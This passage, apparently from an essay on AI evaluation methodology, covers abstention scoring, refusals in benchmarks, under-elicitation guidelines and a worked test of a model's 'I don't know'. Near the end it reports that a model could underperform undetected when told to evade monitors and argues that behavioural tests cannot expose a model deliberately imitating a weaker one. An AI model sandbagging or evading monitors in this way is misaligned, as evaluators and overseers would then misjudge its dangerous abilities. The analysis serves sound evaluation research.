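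The last two rules penalise errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) reports a "net accuracy" of this kind on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its ordinary accuracy was therefore higher, but its net accuracy was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

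None of these rules can show from the first run alone how many questions the model would get right if it attempted them all. That number could be anywhere from 60 to 85, and the second run was needed to narrow it to about 65. If evaluators publish all three counts (right, wrong and abstained), readers can at least apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

### How common scoring teaches models to guess

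*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first rule is one reason models make things up. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, and an abstention scores 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a model that admits its uncertainty will score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

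Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with some invented details. Developers compete on such benchmarks, which gives them a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few tests for invented facts can't outweigh this incentive. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

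The proof shows which reply earns the best score, but not how strongly benchmark scores have shaped any particular model. Developers have other reasons to discourage "I don't know," such as some users' preference for confident answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the stated threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses the same arithmetic to train models, but Kalai and colleagues state the penalty in the question, so a model doesn't score low for failing to guess the evaluator's preferences. An evaluator could also ask the same questions at several thresholds to find out what the model can answer and which answers it still gives when errors lose more points.

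*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes scoring on similar grounds and notes that the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA have no "I don't know" option. Leaving it out makes the tests worse for teaching honesty but better for measuring ability, because the model has to choose an answer to every question. The worst combination for measuring ability is a prompt that invites abstention and a grader that counts it as failure.

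### One refusal, two meanings

A refusal can count as a success in one test and a failure in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. In the tests with fixed prompts, the score is the share of attacks the model refuses. In a test of whether the model could do what those prompts request, the same refusals would look like inability.

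Independent evaluators had this problem with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model whose safeguards pass some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Another company, Artificial Analysis, published only a blend of the two models' answers. Fable 5 also refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log rather than in the reply.

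The blended score is useful to a customer because the customer will get the substitute's answers too. The score that counts refusals as failures shows what Fable 5 itself will do for that customer. Neither score shows what Fable 5 could do in biology, because it attempted almost none of the questions.

### Concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Developers who test for dangerous abilities can avoid many refusals by using a version of the model with fewer safeguards. According to its card, Anthropic evaluated either Fable 5.1 or the less restricted Mythos 5.1, depending on the purpose of the test. It also used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, for example to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign.

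Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The evidence included automated tests and evaluations run by people. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, reports that most evaluators thought the model could do most of the steps but left narrow gaps, and that none rated it a world-leading expert.

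Anthropic also judges the model to be much worse at AI research than the company's own researchers, and says outside testing by the evaluation group METR was consistent with this. OpenAI's main finding about dangerous abilities was that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Neither card's summary cites what the model says about its own abilities as evidence for these conclusions. Anthropic's card reports how often the model abstains, but as a measure of honesty, not of dangerous abilities. An answer of "I don't know" can still affect such conclusions indirectly. If a model gives that answer on a biology test and the grader marks it wrong, the lower score counts as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

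### What the rules require

*Under-elicitation* means failing to bring out an ability that a model has. Guidelines from METR (2024) tell evaluators to sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- *Spurious failures* have a simple fix that works on nearly every task. METR's examples include software bugs, ethical refusals, and a model saying "As a language model, I can't use the internet to do research" when it has internet access.
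- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. Lack of expertise in a subject is one example.
- *Tradeoffs* are failures that an evaluator could fix for one kind of task, but perhaps only by causing problems on another.

The evaluator first works on a development set of tasks, fixing spurious failures and trying in good faith to reduce real ones. The evaluator then runs a separate test set. Real failures there stay in the score, but if a failure is spurious, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success.

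METR's categories treat "I can't" and "I don't know" differently. A false claim to have no internet access is a spurious failure, because any attentive person can see that it is false. When a model answers "I don't know" to a hard chemistry question, an evaluator usually can't tell whether it lacks the fact, can't recall it, or has a high threshold for answering. METR's categories would probably make this answer a real failure, even though GPT-5, when allowed to reason, recovered nearly two thirds of the facts it had stored but could not recall without reasoning. METR does require evaluators to let the model reason step by step, which would prevent many such errors.

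Counting a run as a success risks overestimating the model. A model that wrongly says it can't browse the web might have failed the task even if it had used the browser, so running the task again gives better evidence. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* says the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss fixable ones. METR described the 2024 guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

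The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's abilities, minimising the risk that they miss some of those abilities or that the model deceives them. These methods must at least match what relevant misusers could do to bring out the model's abilities, and must give the model at least the tools and other software it will have in ordinary use.

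The Code also says that evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, for most risks and methods, at least 20 business days. They should have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The Code doesn't mention stated ignorance, but an "I don't know" that hides an ability lowers the estimate in the same way.

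Low scores can also reduce a developer's obligations. The Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. The developer then does not need outside evaluators to test the new model. The other conditions, such as having no known differences that could materially increase the risk, reduce the danger that a new model will qualify only because it abstains more. But graders should count abstentions separately in this comparison too.

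Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce against them from August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported methods with the Code's elicitation requirements. One entry records flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cybersecurity tests, and a scoring method that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

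### Floors without ceilings

When a model writes a working program, its success sets a lower bound on its ability under those conditions, provided that it wasn't luck and nobody gave the model the solution. Failure doesn't set an upper bound by itself, because the model might have succeeded with another prompt, more time or a different tool. To infer an upper bound from failure, an evaluator has to assume that the model was really trying, that the tasks represent the ability well, and that nobody will later find a better way to elicit it.

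Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a similar asymmetry from what the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. An evaluator might have four coloured cards (crimson, scarlet, lime and olive) and be able to tell reds from greens, but not one red from the other or one green from the other. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator shows a card and the examinee must return one that looks the same to the evaluator.

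| What the examinee can tell apart | Result |
|---|---|
| All four cards | Can pass |
| Reds from greens only | Can pass |
| None of the cards | Must fail on at least one |

The third examinee has to respond to crimson and lime in the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The first two can both pass, and their results can be identical. If Π stands for the way someone sorts the cards into groups that look alike, passing on every card shows that

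Π(examinee) ⪯ Π(evaluator)

which means that the examinee draws every distinction the evaluator draws and perhaps more. This is a floor. The evaluator can't find out whether the examinee also distinguishes lime from olive, because the evaluator could not check the answer.

A failure shows that the examinee misses a distinction only if the examinee is "cooperative", which Mahran uses to mean that it passes whenever it can. This includes understanding what the evaluator counts as the same. A model can be sincere without being cooperative. For example, if it answers only when it is 90 percent sure, it will fail some questions it could have answered correctly.

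The theory covers only part of capability. Telling two inputs apart is necessary for any task where they need different answers, but it isn't enough. A program that only copies its input passes the echo test but can't do anything else.

Mahran also applies the theory to models' statements about themselves. A test can expose a model that falsely claims to distinguish two inputs, but no test of its behaviour can refute a false denial, because the model can always behave like one that can't tell them apart. Mahran concludes that a model's "I can't" is no use to an evaluator without testing. This is right for a model that chooses its words strategically, but too strong for ordinary use. Mahran's theorems concern only what an evaluator can establish with certainty, and in Park and colleagues' results, a commercial model's denial multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by three to five.

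Evaluators who suspect a model of underperforming on purpose cannot assume that it is sincere. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to evade its monitors. Mahran proves that no behavioural test can distinguish a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one from a model that is actually weaker, so a safety argument based only on such tests depends on the assumption that the model is cooperating.

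### From one model to "AI"

Academic papers sometimes present one model's failure as a limit of AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. It estimates that 52.5 percent of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested.

The models tested were often far from the best available. The researchers measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the models tested and the best public model at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by about four points a year. Only 18.4 percent of the full papers gave test dates, so the researchers had to estimate most of them. Among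 the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical gap may therefore be much smaller than 10.45 points, though papers that report dates may also be more careful in other ways.

Missing details about test conditions make failures harder to interpret. Only 21.2 percent of the full papers on reasoning models specified whether reasoning was on or off. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine choices, such as the model, prompt and tools, each preserved 90 percent of what the best system could do, and their effects were independent, only 39 percent would remain.

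Gringras and Salahshoor show that many abstracts make broader claims than the tests can support. They did not repeat any of the evaluations with better models, so they don't show that the papers' conclusions are false. Overly broad claims are a bigger problem when they report failures than when they report successes. If an old model could do something, the best current systems probably can too, but an old model's "I don't know" is very weak evidence that they don't know either.

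### When a second task overturns an "I don't know"

Failure alone proves little, so an evaluator often needs a second task to check a model's claim not to know something. The second task can also mislead, for example if the model guesses correctly or the question reveals the answer. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an evaluator can guard against this.

An evaluator asks a model for the formulas of 200 food additives by E number, and the model says "I don't know" to 80 of them. The evaluator then asks about those 80 again, offering four formulas to choose from for each.

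The evaluator first sets aside 40 of the 80 additives and uses the other 40 to find a prompt that works well. Choosing the most successful of many prompts partly selects for luck, so the score must come from questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. If the second task involves further training, the held-out questions must also stay out of the training data, as they did in the tests of unlearned models.

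The prompt must not supply the answer. A prompt that calls E330 "citric acid" would test a different ability. A worked example that gives the formula of E331 might do the same, because E331 is a group of sodium salts of citric acid. The correct formula has to be among the four options, but it should not stand out. If it is the only one that could plausibly belong to a food additive, the model can choose it without knowing anything about E numbers.

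The evaluator asks each question eight times, shuffling the options each time, and counts the question as correct if the model is right more than half the time. A single right answer is not enough, because a model guessing at random would get at least one on 90 percent of the questions. The eight replies to a question are not independent, since the model may make the same guess every time, so the sample size is the 40 questions, not the 320 replies.

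The model gets 26 of the 40 questions right. If it chose one formula at random for each question and stuck to it, it would average 10 right answers, and it would get 26 or more about once in nine million tests. However, random guessing may be the wrong comparison.

The evaluator therefore gives the same test to a control, a model of similar general ability whose training data did not include E numbers. The control gets 14 right, which suggests that the options contain clues after all. If the two models were equally good at the test, a lead this large would occur about once in 150 tests. The lead is still good evidence that the first model knows something about E numbers, but far weaker evidence than the comparison with random guessing suggested.

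A suitable control is hard to find for the strongest models, since few people can train a comparable model without the relevant knowledge. An easier check is to keep the same options and replace the real E numbers with invented ones. The model can't know anything about an invented number, so if it chooses the formulas that were correct for the real numbers more often than chance, the options must contain clues to the answers.

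In this example, the second task overturns the conclusion that the model can't connect any of the 40 numbers with their formulas. It doesn't show that the model can write the formulas without help, which is what a food company would need. To test that, the evaluator would have to ask for a best guess without giving options. The second task also doesn't show that every "I don't know" was wrong. If the model guesses as well as the control whenever it lacks the answer, a score of 26 means that it recognised about 18 of the 40 formulas and guessed at the other 22. The evaluator can't tell from the total which 18 it recognised.
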